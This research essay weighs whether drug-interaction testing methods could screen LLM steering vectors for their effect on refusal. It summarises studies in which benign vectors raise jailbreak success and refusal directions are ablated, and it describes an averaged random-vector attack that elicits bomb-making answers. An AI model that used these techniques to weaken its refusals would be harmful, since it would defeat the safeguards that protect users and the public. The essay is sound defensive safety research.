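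The same cosine can go with very different increases in attack success, depending on the model and the attack. Under prefix injection, lowering the cosine by 0.1 goes with an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of strength on Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 4 points on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same drop goes with an extra 2 points for plain requests and 18 under prefix injection. Whereas M12 uses a single cutoff of 0.02 for every drug that might reversibly inhibit an enzyme, a cosine cutoff would have to be specific to a model and an attack. To set it, the developer would first need full test results for a range of vectors.

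These percentages also come from only nine vectors per model. The cosines tend to fall into two groups, one on each side of zero, and a line through two groups can account for most of the variation while ranking the vectors within each group badly. The researchers measured the line's fit on the same vectors they used to fit it, but a screen would have to work on new vectors.

A vector that points towards refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests. On the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards the refusal direction, sharply increased these false refusals, while a vector for self-awareness, which points the other way, reduced them.

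### How a shift in activations could weaken refusal

Xiong and colleagues use their threshold model of refusal to explain how this could work. They found that a linear classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy at every layer. Suppose that the model compares a similar score, ⟨*w*, *h*⟩, with its threshold, where *h* is the activation and *w* is the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. Steering changes the score to

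⟨*w*, *h* + *αv*⟩ = ⟨*w*, *h*⟩ + *α*⟨*w*, *v*⟩

so every request shifts by the same amount, *α*⟨*w*, *v*⟩. If *w* and *v* both have length 1, the shift is the steering strength times the cosine.

The numbers in this example are invented because the main text of their paper gives no measured values for this model. Suppose the threshold is 10. A plain harmful request scores 13, and the same request inside a jailbreak scores 11, so the unsteered model refuses both. A developer then adds a JSON vector with a cosine of −0.2 to *w*, at a strength of 8, which shifts both scores by 8 × (−0.2) = −1.6. The model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 11.4, but answers the jailbroken version, which scores 9.4. At a strength of 16, the shift is −3.2, and the plain request also falls below the threshold, to 9.8.

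In this model, the danger depends on the shift and on the request's margin, which is how far above the threshold it started. The cosine leaves out both the steering strength and the margin. M12's ratio for reversible inhibition accounts for both dose and potency. By analogy, a screen for steering should divide the shift by the smallest margin among the requests the language model should refuse, including jailbroken ones.

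Xiong and colleagues looked for the effects of steering in two places, starting with the opening of the reply. They fed the steered and unsteered models 125 harmful replies that another model had written to HarmBench requests, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For both the compliance vector and the JSON vector, the difference was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

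This fits the hypothesis that safety training acts mainly on a reply's opening. But the test's design may explain part of the pattern. Once the input contains several words of a harmful reply, even the unsteered model tends strongly to continue it, so the steered and unsteered models will agree more. The JSON result is also ambiguous, because a vector that produces JSON has to change the opening whether or not it affects refusal.

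The researchers also examined the activations for the prompts, plotting them in two dimensions and drawing a line between the harmful and harmless prompts. After steering, 60.8% of the harmful prompts fell on the harmless side with the compliance vector, and 58.2% did with the JSON vector. This suggests that the JSON vector makes the model's activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones.

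The plot is a poor measure of danger, though. The two vectors have nearly the same score, but the compliance vector increased harmful answers to plain requests by 1.4 to 2 times as much as the JSON vector did, depending on the model. The plot also distorts distances, because it uses t-SNE to fit thousands of dimensions onto a page. The linear classifier's score in the full space would be a better measure.

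### Where the threshold model fails

If steering simply shifts a score, reversing the vector should reverse the effect. This roughly held in the experiments with nine vectors and on the two Qwen models that Li and Kasneci tested, but not on their third model, Llama-3.1-8B. There, the power-seeking vector raised the success rate of refusal suppression by 21.0 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 20.7 points at −1.5. A single linear score cannot explain both increases, because if steering lowers it at one strength, reversing the vector would raise it.

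This result also shows a weakness in the slope used to test the cosine. The power-seeking vector does serious damage in both directions, but its slope would be (21.0 − 20.7)/3, or 0.1 points per unit of strength, which would make it look harmless.

Li and Kasneci also tested a vector for concise answers on Qwen2.5-7B. It raised the success rate of the AutoDAN attack from 44% to 71% but lowered that of the GCG attack from 38% to 17%. A uniform shift in one score would have moved both rates in the same direction. GCG may be a special case, because it searches for strings of characters that work on a particular model, and steering may change the model enough that they no longer work. Even so, a developer who had tested the vector only with GCG would have concluded that it made the model safer.

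### Removing the refusal component

If a vector's overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, removing the overlap should prevent it. The researchers behind *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this by subtracting the overlapping part before steering:

*v*⊥ = *v* − ⟨*v*, *r*⟩*r*

Here *r* has length 1, and the new vector is at right angles to it. The effect of steering on attack success shrank on every model, by 15–25% on most of them. On Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap seems to cause part of the effect, but most of the effect remained, even on models where the cosine had accounted for around 90% of the variation.

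Li and Kasneci found similar results on two of their three models. The table shows attack success rates at a strength of 1, averaged over three vectors and seven test conditions.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

Removal undid nearly half of the increase on Qwen2.5-14B, but only about a seventh on the other two models. In the worst case on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate stayed at about 51%.

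A steering vector's cosine with the standard refusal direction can predict harm well even if that overlap causes little of the harm. Vectors that oppose this direction may also oppose other directions that support refusal, and those overlaps remain after researchers remove the first one. Another possible explanation is that later layers recompute the removed component from the rest of the activation. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* suggests both explanations but does not measure this recomputation.

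For a screen, prediction matters more than causation, so the weak effect of removal doesn't rule one out. But a marker that is only associated with the cause can stop working when vectors come from a different source, and all nine vectors came from the same kind of multiple-choice question.

### Refusal has more than one direction

Independent evidence supports the first explanation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones, with little effect on other behaviour.

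They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They took several directions at right angles to one another and combined them in any non-negative proportions, which gives a cone. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably, especially in small models. A steering vector could be at right angles to the standard refusal direction and still oppose another direction in the cone.

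Even directions at right angles can interact. Wollschläger and colleagues removed the standard refusal direction from a model's activations and found that a second refusal direction, at right angles to the first, also became weaker in later layers. Removing the second direction likewise weakened the first. A cosine calculated at the steering layer therefore can't show everything the steering vector will do, because each later layer transforms the activations nonlinearly.

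They then searched for refusal directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several. Removing more of these at once from Gemma-2-2B made it answer more harmful requests. Removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the standard direction.

A screen could compare a vector with several refusal directions instead of one, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some regions. The harmful part of a steering vector also seems to differ from one vector to another. Li and Kasneci used constrained ablation to learn a separate harmful direction for each of three traits, and the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. The directions overlap, but none could stand in for the others the way midazolam does for other drugs that depend on CYP3A.

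Two vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still work through mostly the same parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues made refusal vectors by three methods, and the vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the sets of connections through which they acted overlapped by about 90%, and the set found for one vector also worked for the others.

### Harmful vectors with a cosine near zero

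The most direct evidence against a cosine screen comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who compared the 30 most harmful of their 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features with a refusal direction. The average cosine was 0.027, and the worst feature, which made Llama-3.1-8B answer 35 of the 100 harmful requests, had a cosine of 0.0052.

These values are about as low as chance would produce. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. The features were added at three quarters of the length of a typical activation, so the worst one moved the activations along the refusal direction by only 0.4% of their length. Such a small shift seems unlikely to explain 35 harmful answers.

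Random vectors also weaken refusal, although they are almost always nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so the size of the disturbance probably matters. Direction must also matter, because the researchers added all 1,000 features at the same strength and layer, and the worst one did more than seven times as much harm as the average. That feature's cosine with this refusal direction does not capture the effect.

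Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with refusal in a more complicated, nonlinear way. They found that random steering did the most damage in the early and middle layers and much less in the late ones. They take this as a sign that steering disrupts refusal while the model is still forming it, although a vector added late also has fewer layers left to affect.

The test used only one refusal direction and covered only the most harmful features. Without the cosines of the other 970, we can't tell whether the cosine predicts harm at all for features of this kind. The result is still compatible with the strong correlation found for the nine trait vectors, because a vector that strongly opposes the refusal direction is likely to be harmful for that reason, but other vectors may be harmful for different reasons.

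### What a screen could do

A strongly negative cosine is a good reason to suspect a vector, especially on a model where the developer has already seen the relationship hold. The cosine could help the developer choose between two vectors that produce JSON equally well, or decide which of thousands of features to test first.

A cosine near zero has not been shown to mean that a vector is safe. Any cutoff loose enough to pass most random directions would also have passed the worst feature that Korznikov and colleagues found. In drug testing, by contrast, a pass is reliable enough to end the investigation of that mechanism. A developer would still have to run the full safety test on a vector that passed the cosine screen, so the screen saves work only if the developer rejects failing vectors without running that test.

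To find out whether any cutoff could clear vectors as safe, researchers would need to measure the cosine and attack success rate for many vectors from different sources, then count the harmful ones that pass. The 1,000 features would be a convenient start, since their rates of harmful answers are already known.

Other measurements that need little compute might work better, such as the probability of a refusal in the first few tokens, with and without steering, on a fixed set of harmful prompts. This doesn't require full replies or a judge, and it includes the effects of the later layers because the model is run. Li and Kasneci already use such a measure when they correct vectors, comparing the probabilities of typical refusal words over four tokens. Measuring early refusal probability would probably miss some failures, including the replies in which a steered model opened with a disclaimer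 and then supplied the harmful content.

A screen could also combine several measurements, as M12 does. It could set limits on a vector's cosine with several refusal directions, its length relative to the activations, and the change it causes in the probability of refusal. This proposal is based on analogy and would need the same validation as the cosine.

A developer with a single vector has little reason to use any of these screens. The full test is far cheaper than a drug study in human volunteers, so there is much less to gain from avoiding it.

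### Pharmacokinetic or pharmacodynamic?

M12's cutoffs apply only to pharmacokinetic interactions. If steering is closer to a pharmacodynamic interaction, the natural model is how regulators assess opioids and benzodiazepines, by looking at what happens when people take both.

There is a good case for this view. Steering leaves the trained weights unchanged, so everything that safety training put into the model is still there. The steering vector and the safety training both affect whether the reply begins as a refusal or an answer, and they push in opposite directions. In pharmacology, that would be antagonism between two drugs, both present at their usual concentrations. The multiple refusal directions also fit this view, since two drugs can affect breathing through different receptors, and blocking one receptor would not remove the other drug's effect.

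On the contrary reading, the counterpart of a drug's concentration is the strength of the refusal signal that the activations carry to the later layers. A steering vector that weakens this signal then resembles a drug that speeds up the enzyme breaking down a protective medicine, so that too little of the medicine stays in the blood. The unchanged weights are weak evidence against this comparison. Ketoconazole inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4 without altering its gene, and the enzyme's activity returns once the drug has gone, just as refusal returns when the developer stops adding the vector.

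Researchers could test which reading fits a given vector by running harmful prompts with and without steering and measuring the refusal signal at each later layer, using several refusal directions or a classifier like the one Xiong and colleagues trained. If the signal falls and the model complies, the interaction resembles a pharmacokinetic one, and the ratio of the steered to the unsteered signal would correspond to the AUC ratio. If the model complies even though the signal stays the same, the vector must be acting on something else that determines the reply, as in a pharmacodynamic interaction.

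The answer may differ between vectors. Those that strongly oppose the refusal direction weaken the signal directly, at least at the layer where the developer adds them. The harmful features with cosines near zero might weaken it in later layers or leave it intact. Until researchers have measured this for benign vectors, the pharmacodynamic reading is the safer basis for policy, because it requires testing the steered model's behaviour and doesn't assume that anyone has found the right quantity to measure.

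## Why a steering vector is not a fixed compound

The tests in M12 take several things about medicines for granted:

- A tablet contains the same molecule in every batch.
- More of a drug has more of an effect, so a study at the highest recommended dose shows the largest interaction.
- The body absorbs and clears a drug at rates that researchers can measure, so they can calculate how much of it reaches an enzyme.
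- Patients differ from one another, but they don't search for the combination that will do the most harm.

None of these holds fully for a steering vector. In some cases the developer only has to run a different test, but in others the reasoning that lets a drug regulator rely on a few studies does not apply.

### Identity

Ketoconazole has the same chemical structure whoever makes it, but "a JSON vector" names only a purpose, which many different lists of numbers can serve. The list a developer gets depends on the examples, the method, the layer and the model version.

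In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, and varied only the type of prompt around the questions. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. The vectors still steered about equally well on average.

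Two steering vectors with the same purpose are more like terfenadine and fexofenadine, which treat the same symptoms but don't carry the same danger, than like two batches of one drug. Braun studied the intended effects, so it is still unclear how much such vectors differ in their effect on refusal. If they point in very different directions, there is no reason to expect the same side effects.

Even a steering vector's intended effect varies from question to question. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), every type of prompt produced vectors that worked on average, but on 29% to 43% of test questions they shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in the wrong direction. A small shift may not have changed the model's answer. The vectors were more reliable when the example pairs used to build them had similar activation differences,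 which a developer can check before steering.

The choice of training examples matters most when there is only one. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B-it, each trained on a single example to defeat refusal, using the same settings. With the most effective vector, the model gave harmful answers to 96.9% of HarmBench's test requests, but only three vectors exceeded 70%. This result shows how much a vector's effect can depend on one example, but it doesn't measure the danger of benign steering because these vectors were designed to be harmful.

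Changing the model can also change a vector's effect. Developers sometimes write a vector into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of such an edit, even when much of the steered behaviour disappeared. Checking that the vector was still in the weights would therefore not have revealed the loss.

Moving a vector to a different model is harder still, because the two models' activation vectors may differ in length, and the same position may not mean the same thing in both. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) addresses this by learning a mapping between two models. Transferred vectors for changing the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and results for format instructions were weaker. Transfer may be easier between models in the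 same family. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which vectors for behaviours such as power-seeking transferred within a family.

A developer can fix a vector's identity more exactly than a drug company can fix a tablet's, because a finished vector is a file and every copy is identical. Medicines made in living cells, such as monoclonal antibodies, vary slightly between batches, so regulators control how companies make them. A developer can similarly treat the vector, model version, layer, steered tokens and strength as one product. The comparison with drug testing therefore holds even though these details vary, as long as developers report each safety result with the configuration they tested.

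### Dose and response

Unlike a milligram, a unit of steering strength has no fixed meaning. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) notes that activation size differs between models and between layers of the same model, so the strength needed differs too.

Korznikov and colleagues set a vector's strength relative to the typical activation, much as doctors dose some drugs by body weight. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested this approach by measuring the strength at which a vector has half its full effect, the equivalent of a drug's EC50. Across six combinations of model and vector, this strength varied by a factor of 479. Dividing it by the size of each model's activations reduced the factor to 22, still above the limit of 10 that Pinto had set in advance. Without one outlier, Gemma-3-12B, the factor would have been 2.7. Relative strength is a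 much better unit than raw strength, but it can still mislead on a new model.

Pinto also compared ordinary chat with an agent setting, in which the model uses tools over several turns. For a vector that suppresses refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength fell from 17.0 in chat to 6.2 in the agent setting. A strength chosen in chat would therefore be nearly three times what is needed for the same effect in an agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the half-effect strength rose from 4.8 to 5.9, although a stricter analysis could not exclude zero change. If the product is an agent, a safety test in chat can therefore use the wrong dose.

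Theory gives some reason to expect orderly dose-response curves. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which every concept has its own set of tokens. As strength rises, the total probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens behave differently, becoming more likely up to a certain strength and then less likely. The model's average prediction error also grows. For small strengths the increase is approximately

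ΔCE(*α*) ≈ ½ *V* *α*²

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, and *V* measures how unevenly the vector favours some tokens over others. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage to prediction. At very large strengths, the output of a real model stops depending on the prompt at all. In experiments on eleven models, the curves for concepts were mostly S-shaped, as the theory predicts.

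*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found even cleaner curves for a vector that shifts a model towards long time horizons. Across 468 fits, an S-shaped curve matched the data almost perfectly. The curves were about three times as steep in the deepest quarter of the layers as in the shallowest, so a vector added in a late layer worked almost like a switch. However, the researchers measured the effect in the model's final activations, and written replies may be less regular.

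Other behaviours respond differently as steering strength increases. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits of one model. The effects of the autonomy and deference vectors grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. The vector for eagerness to use tools worsened performance at intermediate strengths and produced a new, stable pattern at high ones. The other two only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Neither the vector's length nor the layer predicted which of these would happen.

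These studies all concern intended effects, but the side effect on refusal can change less predictably with steering strength. Korznikov and colleagues steered with 1,000 random vectors at each of several strengths and asked for bomb-making instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers reached 18% at the highest strength, where the added vector was twice the length of a typical activation. On Falcon3-7B, the rate peaked at 3% when the vector was three quarters of that typical length, then fell because stronger steering made the replies incoherent and the judge counted those as safe. Testing Falcon3-7B only at the highest strength would have missed this peak.

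Unlike a medicine, a steering vector can also be given in a negative dose. Developers subtract a vector to suppress the trait it stands for. The table gives the change in attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, averaged over Li and Kasneci's three vectors.

| Attack | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +8.0 | +24.4 |
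| Refusal suppression | +13.2 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +6.0 | +26.5 | +36.7 |
| AIM | +19.0 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +13.8 |
| AutoDAN | +23.6 | +12.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +14.3 | +29.9 |

Negative steering looks harmless at every strength on plain requests, but under the AIM attack it does more damage at −1.5 than positive steering does at +1.5. The effect of AIM hardly changes between −0.5 and +1, then jumps by almost 13 points, so someone extrapolating from the weaker strengths would have expected almost no change. This pattern was largely absent on the two Qwen models.

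Drugs can be irregular too. The body clears phenytoin, one of the epilepsy drugs mentioned earlier, through enzymes that become saturated at ordinary doses. If the body can remove at most *V*max per day, a daily dose *D* leads to a steady concentration of

*C* = *K*m × *D* / (*V*max − *D*)

where *K*m is the concentration at which removal runs at half its maximum rate. With an invented *V*max of 500 mg, raising the dose from 300 to 400 mg raises the concentration from 1.5 to 4 times *K*m. A third more drug gives 2.7 times the concentration. Doctors still use phenytoin, but they measure its level in the blood and change the dose in small steps.

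An irregular curve is therefore a reason to test more strengths, but a developer who ships a vector at one fixed strength mainly needs the result at that strength. The analogy fails only for M12's shortcut of studying the highest dose and assuming that every lower dose is safer.

### When the input sets the strength

Some methods have no fixed strength to measure, because the developer sets a target value along the steering direction and the dose depends on each token's current value. Under the JSON rule that Xiong and colleagues used, if the target is 10, a token at 9 gets an addition of 1, a token at −5 gets 15, and a token at 12 gets −2.

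*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a different rule, which weakens steering when an activation already points in the desired direction, and reduces it or switches it off when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the vector.

Some insulin pumps similarly set the dose from a continuous measurement of the patient's blood sugar, and regulators have to evaluate the dosing rule along with the insulin. With steering, however, an attacker writes part of the text from which the rule calculates the steering strength. An attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt could trigger unusually strong steering without knowing that any steering exists. The strengths a developer observes on everyday prompts would then be a poor guide to the strengths under attack. The second rule might help the developer by switching the steering off when a jailbreak prompt is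 strange enough, but that needs testing on real attacks.

### What replaces absorption and elimination

A model doesn't absorb a vector or break it down, so a vector has no half-life. The software adds the full amount at the chosen layer for every token the developer chooses to steer. M12's calculations go from a drug's dose to its concentration at an enzyme, then to the change in another drug's level. A counterpart for steering would go from the steering strength to the shift in later activations, then to the change in refusal.

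Part of this path is simple. Because the residual stream is a running total, the added vector stays in it all the way to the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered final state, before the model's last normalisation step, as

*h* + *αv* + *R*(*α*)

The first term is the original state at the steering layer, and the second is the vector. The last term, *R*(*α*), contains everything the later layers compute, including any changes the vector causes. We can calculate the first two terms in advance, but we generally have to run the model to find *R*(*α*).

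*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes closest to an elimination study. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting internal change, the effect should have persisted after the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. The vector seems to work like a reversible inhibitor, which acts only while it is present, rather than like paroxetine, which inactivates its enzyme. However, the tasks concerned properties of words, and refusal may behave differently.

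Some of the vector's effect inside the model is also predictable. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Cheng and colleagues showed that the vector's direct contribution to what a head passes on depends only on the vector, not on the prompt. How strongly the head weights each token still varies with the prompt.

Knowing the delivered dose of a steering vector may not be enough to predict the response, though. Pinto measured how far one unit of strength moved the activations, the closest equivalent to a drug's bioavailability. For Llama-3.1-8B, a unit moved them 19% further in the agent setting than in chat, which should have lowered the half-effect strength, but the half-effect strength rose. In two of the three cases that Pinto checked, the delivered dose predicted a change in the wrong direction, and in the other it explained only 3%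 of the change.

The effect can also outlast the steering, because each word in the reply influences the words after it. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), researchers steered OLMo 3 7B only at the last token of a prompt, and the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Steering only a short opening section of the reply kept most of the intended effect and damaged general ability less than steering throughout.

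*VERS* (2026) found little persistence of this kind. Editing a reasoning model's activations at breaks in the text strongly changed the next token but barely affected the others. The overall effect lasted through long answers because the editing was repeated at each break, like a medicine taken every few hours. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), however, argues that repeated additions can compound across layers and tokens until they damage the output. These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of edits at different places, but they don't give developers a general rule for how long an effect lasts.

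A developer can give steering something like a drug's half-life. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a steering strength that starts high and declines with each token the model writes. This may do little for safety. If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, as Xiong and colleagues suppose, steering is strongest where refusal is most fragile.

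Several groups have tried to predict the effects of steering without a full test:

- *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses only the unsteered model. Its researchers found that the size of a side effect depends largely on which behaviour is affected, while its direction also depends on what the vector is for. Their method concentrates on forecasting the direction. For refusal, that would mean predicting whether a given vector weakens or strengthens it.
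- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that sparse-autoencoder features with many close neighbours were easier to steer with. The correlation was moderate (0.44 in size, over 89 features), and its researchers left side effects for later work.
- Pinto had a formula that ranked the first four or five models perfectly by how far the half-effect strength would shift between chat and agent. It then predicted a shift in the wrong direction for the next model, Gemma-3-12B.

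Under M12, a company can replace a trial with a simulation once the simulation has reproduced known results. Pinto's formula failed that kind of check. A reliable forecast of whether a vector raises or lowers the attack success rate would help a developer decide which vectors to test first, but it would not give the rate itself, whereas M12's models do give an AUC ratio. The comparison therefore partly fails, because a drug company can measure one interaction and calculate others, but a developer has to test each new configuration.

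### Models that resist steering

A patient's body often counteracts a drug's effect, for example by retaining salt and water when a medicine lowers blood pressure. Some language models show a comparable resistance to steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models for simple explanations while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant answer while the steering continued.

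Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time. There were no such restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate to 14.8%. These figures count only explicit written corrections, so recovery without one may be more common.

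Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the off-topic text. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and nearly always successfully. But the text alone did not explain how well the steered model stayed on topic after a correction. Recovery was most common in a narrow range of steering strengths, just below the level at which steering badly degraded the answers.

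An informal experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that larger models are harder to steer into false statements. The experiment steered Gemma 3 models toward calling a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl, and the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of questions and one simple method, and a commenter who used a different method on four sizes of Gemma 3 saw no clear limit.

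Resistance of this kind would help safety if a model that had begun a harmful answer could stop and refuse. McKenzie and colleagues used harmless prompts, so they did not test this. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the effect of steering on jailbreaks grew with model size, which is evidence against such a benefit. For now, a developer can't count on resistance to protect refusal. Resistance does affect measurement, because a judge has to read the whole reply to see whether it ends in a refusal.

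When a commenter on the same post compared steering vectors to drugs, the post's author raised a more basic objection, that drugs alter the general working of the brain and cannot insert specific content, such as the belief that your name is Jonas Jarlsson. A steering vector can push a model towards one topic. This difference is real, but it matters less for interactions, because random vectors, which carry no particular content, also weaken refusal.

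### The adversary

Drug trials estimate how often harm occurs among people who take their medicines more or less as directed, whereas someone attacking a steered model looks for the rare input that causes harm. Automated jailbreaks such as CoP revise their prompts based on the steered model's replies, so the search adapts to whatever weakness the vector has introduced.

A low measured rate of harmful answers is less reassuring than a low rate of drug side effects, because attackers can search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 varied prompts and gets no harmful answers. With 95% confidence, the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%. But if the rate is 0.1%, someone who tries 3,000 such prompts has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. They can also publish a successful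 prompt for anyone to use, whereas a heart-rhythm problem that affects one patient in a thousand stays at that rate.

The problem is worse when a service lets its customers do the steering. Korznikov and colleagues collected 20 random vectors that each made a model answer one bomb-making request, and averaged them. Finding the 20 typically took 100 to 500 attempts. On other harmful requests, the averaged vector produced about four times as many harmful answers as random vectors did, on average across the models. On Falcon3-7B the rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, although on Qwen2.5-32B it fell. The method requires only the ability to steer the model and read its replies, without access to its weights or a collection of harmful data.

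Some people deliberately take benzodiazepines with opioids because the combination feels stronger, and interaction studies don't prevent this. But they mainly endanger themselves, and they can't try thousands of combinations in an afternoon, as someone attacking a model can. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are more like an attacker who adapts, but regulators don't deal with resistance through interaction studies either. The comparison with drug-interaction testing fails for deliberate attacks, so a developer needs the methods of security testing and can't treat an average rate of harm as a forecast of what determined attackers will achieve.

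### What a developer can do that a drug company can't

Models also have advantages as test subjects. Volunteers in an interaction study may need days between treatments for the first drug to clear, but a developer can give the same prompt to two copies of one model, one with the vector and one without. If the software always picks the most probable next token, the vector is the only difference between them. Nothing carries over once the conversation is cleared, and there are no participants to drop out. Developers can also study the most dangerous combinations, because the test itself injures nobody. Tests can be much larger than human trials, too. Korznikov and colleagues generated about 100,000 replies for a single set of 1,000 vectors.

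Patients differ in ways a drug company can't change, such as whether they have a working CYP2D6 enzyme. Every copy of a steered model is the same, so the variation that matters is in the prompts.

A developer who can run the exact product doesn't need a universal unit of strength, a smooth dose-response curve or a theory of how the vector travels through the layers. However, the results apply only to that product. Being able to repeat tests easily reduces attackers' advantage but doesn't remove it, and attackers can copy an open-weight model as many times as the developer can.

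## Designing a test of the steered model before release

A developer releases a steered model as a single product. The developer chooses the model, the vector and the strength, and users can't adjust or remove any of them. When two drugs are prescribed separately, a doctor can still change one dose or stop one drug. The closest medical counterpart of a steered model is therefore a fixed combination, which is two or more active drugs sold as one product. A company that makes one can decide whether that mixture is safe and useful at those doses without first predicting how it will behave with every other medicine.

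The comparison is weaker for a service that lets customers choose from a catalogue of vectors. Such a service resembles a pharmacy, where the customer decides what to combine.

Under FDA's *Codevelopment of Two or More New Investigational Drugs for Use in Combination* (2013), drugs sold together in one tablet or package get one marketing application and one label, which describes the combination, while drugs sold separately each get their own. By analogy, a developer who ships a steering vector should publish safety results for the steered model, because the original model's results describe a different product.

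### The rules for fixed combinations

In the United States, combinations of prescription drugs are governed by section 300.50 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans* (2025). A company may combine drugs in one dosage form if each contributes to the claimed effects and the doses make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need them together. A component can also qualify by making the main drug safer, more effective or harder to abuse.

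A similar rule for steering would reject some vectors before anyone tested their safety. One is the compliance vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which hardly any users needed. The evidence that the JSON vector helps that model is also weak. Xiong and colleagues found that the rate of valid JSON rose from 63% to 69% on 100 prompts. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from 5 points worse to 17 points better. They measured the harm on 400 requests, so they know much more about the harm than about the benefit.

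EMA's *Guideline on clinical development of fixed combination medicinal products* (2015), a draft for public consultation, has three basic requirements:

- The company has to justify the combination on medical and pharmacological grounds.
- It has to show that every active component contributes and that the benefits outweigh the risks, at every combination of doses it sells.
- It has to show that its evidence applies to the actual product.

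*EMA Adopts Updated Guideline on Fixed Dose Combination Drugs* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the final version kept the first two requirements. The draft also states that doctors' past use of the drugs together isn't enough by itself to prove a favourable balance. Similarly, the popularity of steering among developers wouldn't show that a particular vector is safe.

Companies often run trials of drug combinations with separate tablets. Before patients can switch to a combined tablet, the company has to show that it delivers equivalent amounts of each drug to the body. A developer has the same problem when moving a steered model from research code to a commercial service, which may compress the model's weights to save memory, add a hidden system prompt or steer different tokens. The safety test should therefore run on the system that customers will use.

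Regulators also have guidance on when to test a drug combination for toxicity in animals. The ICH guideline M3(R2), published in the US by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025), bases its recommendations on how much clinical experience there is with each drug. It counts a drug as "early" if it has gone no further than phase 2, the first trials of whether a drug works.

| Experience with the two drugs | When to run a combination toxicity study |
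|---|---|
| Both well studied, with adequate experience of joint use | Generally not needed |
| Both well studied, without that experience | Before large or long trials, and before marketing |
| One well studied, one early | Before later-stage trials or trials longer than a month |
| Both early | Before trials of the combination |

A new vector on a widely used model should be tested for safety before any pilot with the public, because benign vectors have already weakened refusal in several models. Among the drug cases in the table, it most resembles a well-studied drug combined with an early one, which would allow a small pilot before the full test. But the table covers only combinations that raise no particular concern. When there is a specific concern, such as two drugs that damage the same organ, the study should generally come before people take the combination. The evidence of weakened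 refusal is a comparable reason to test first.

### What a factorial trial shows

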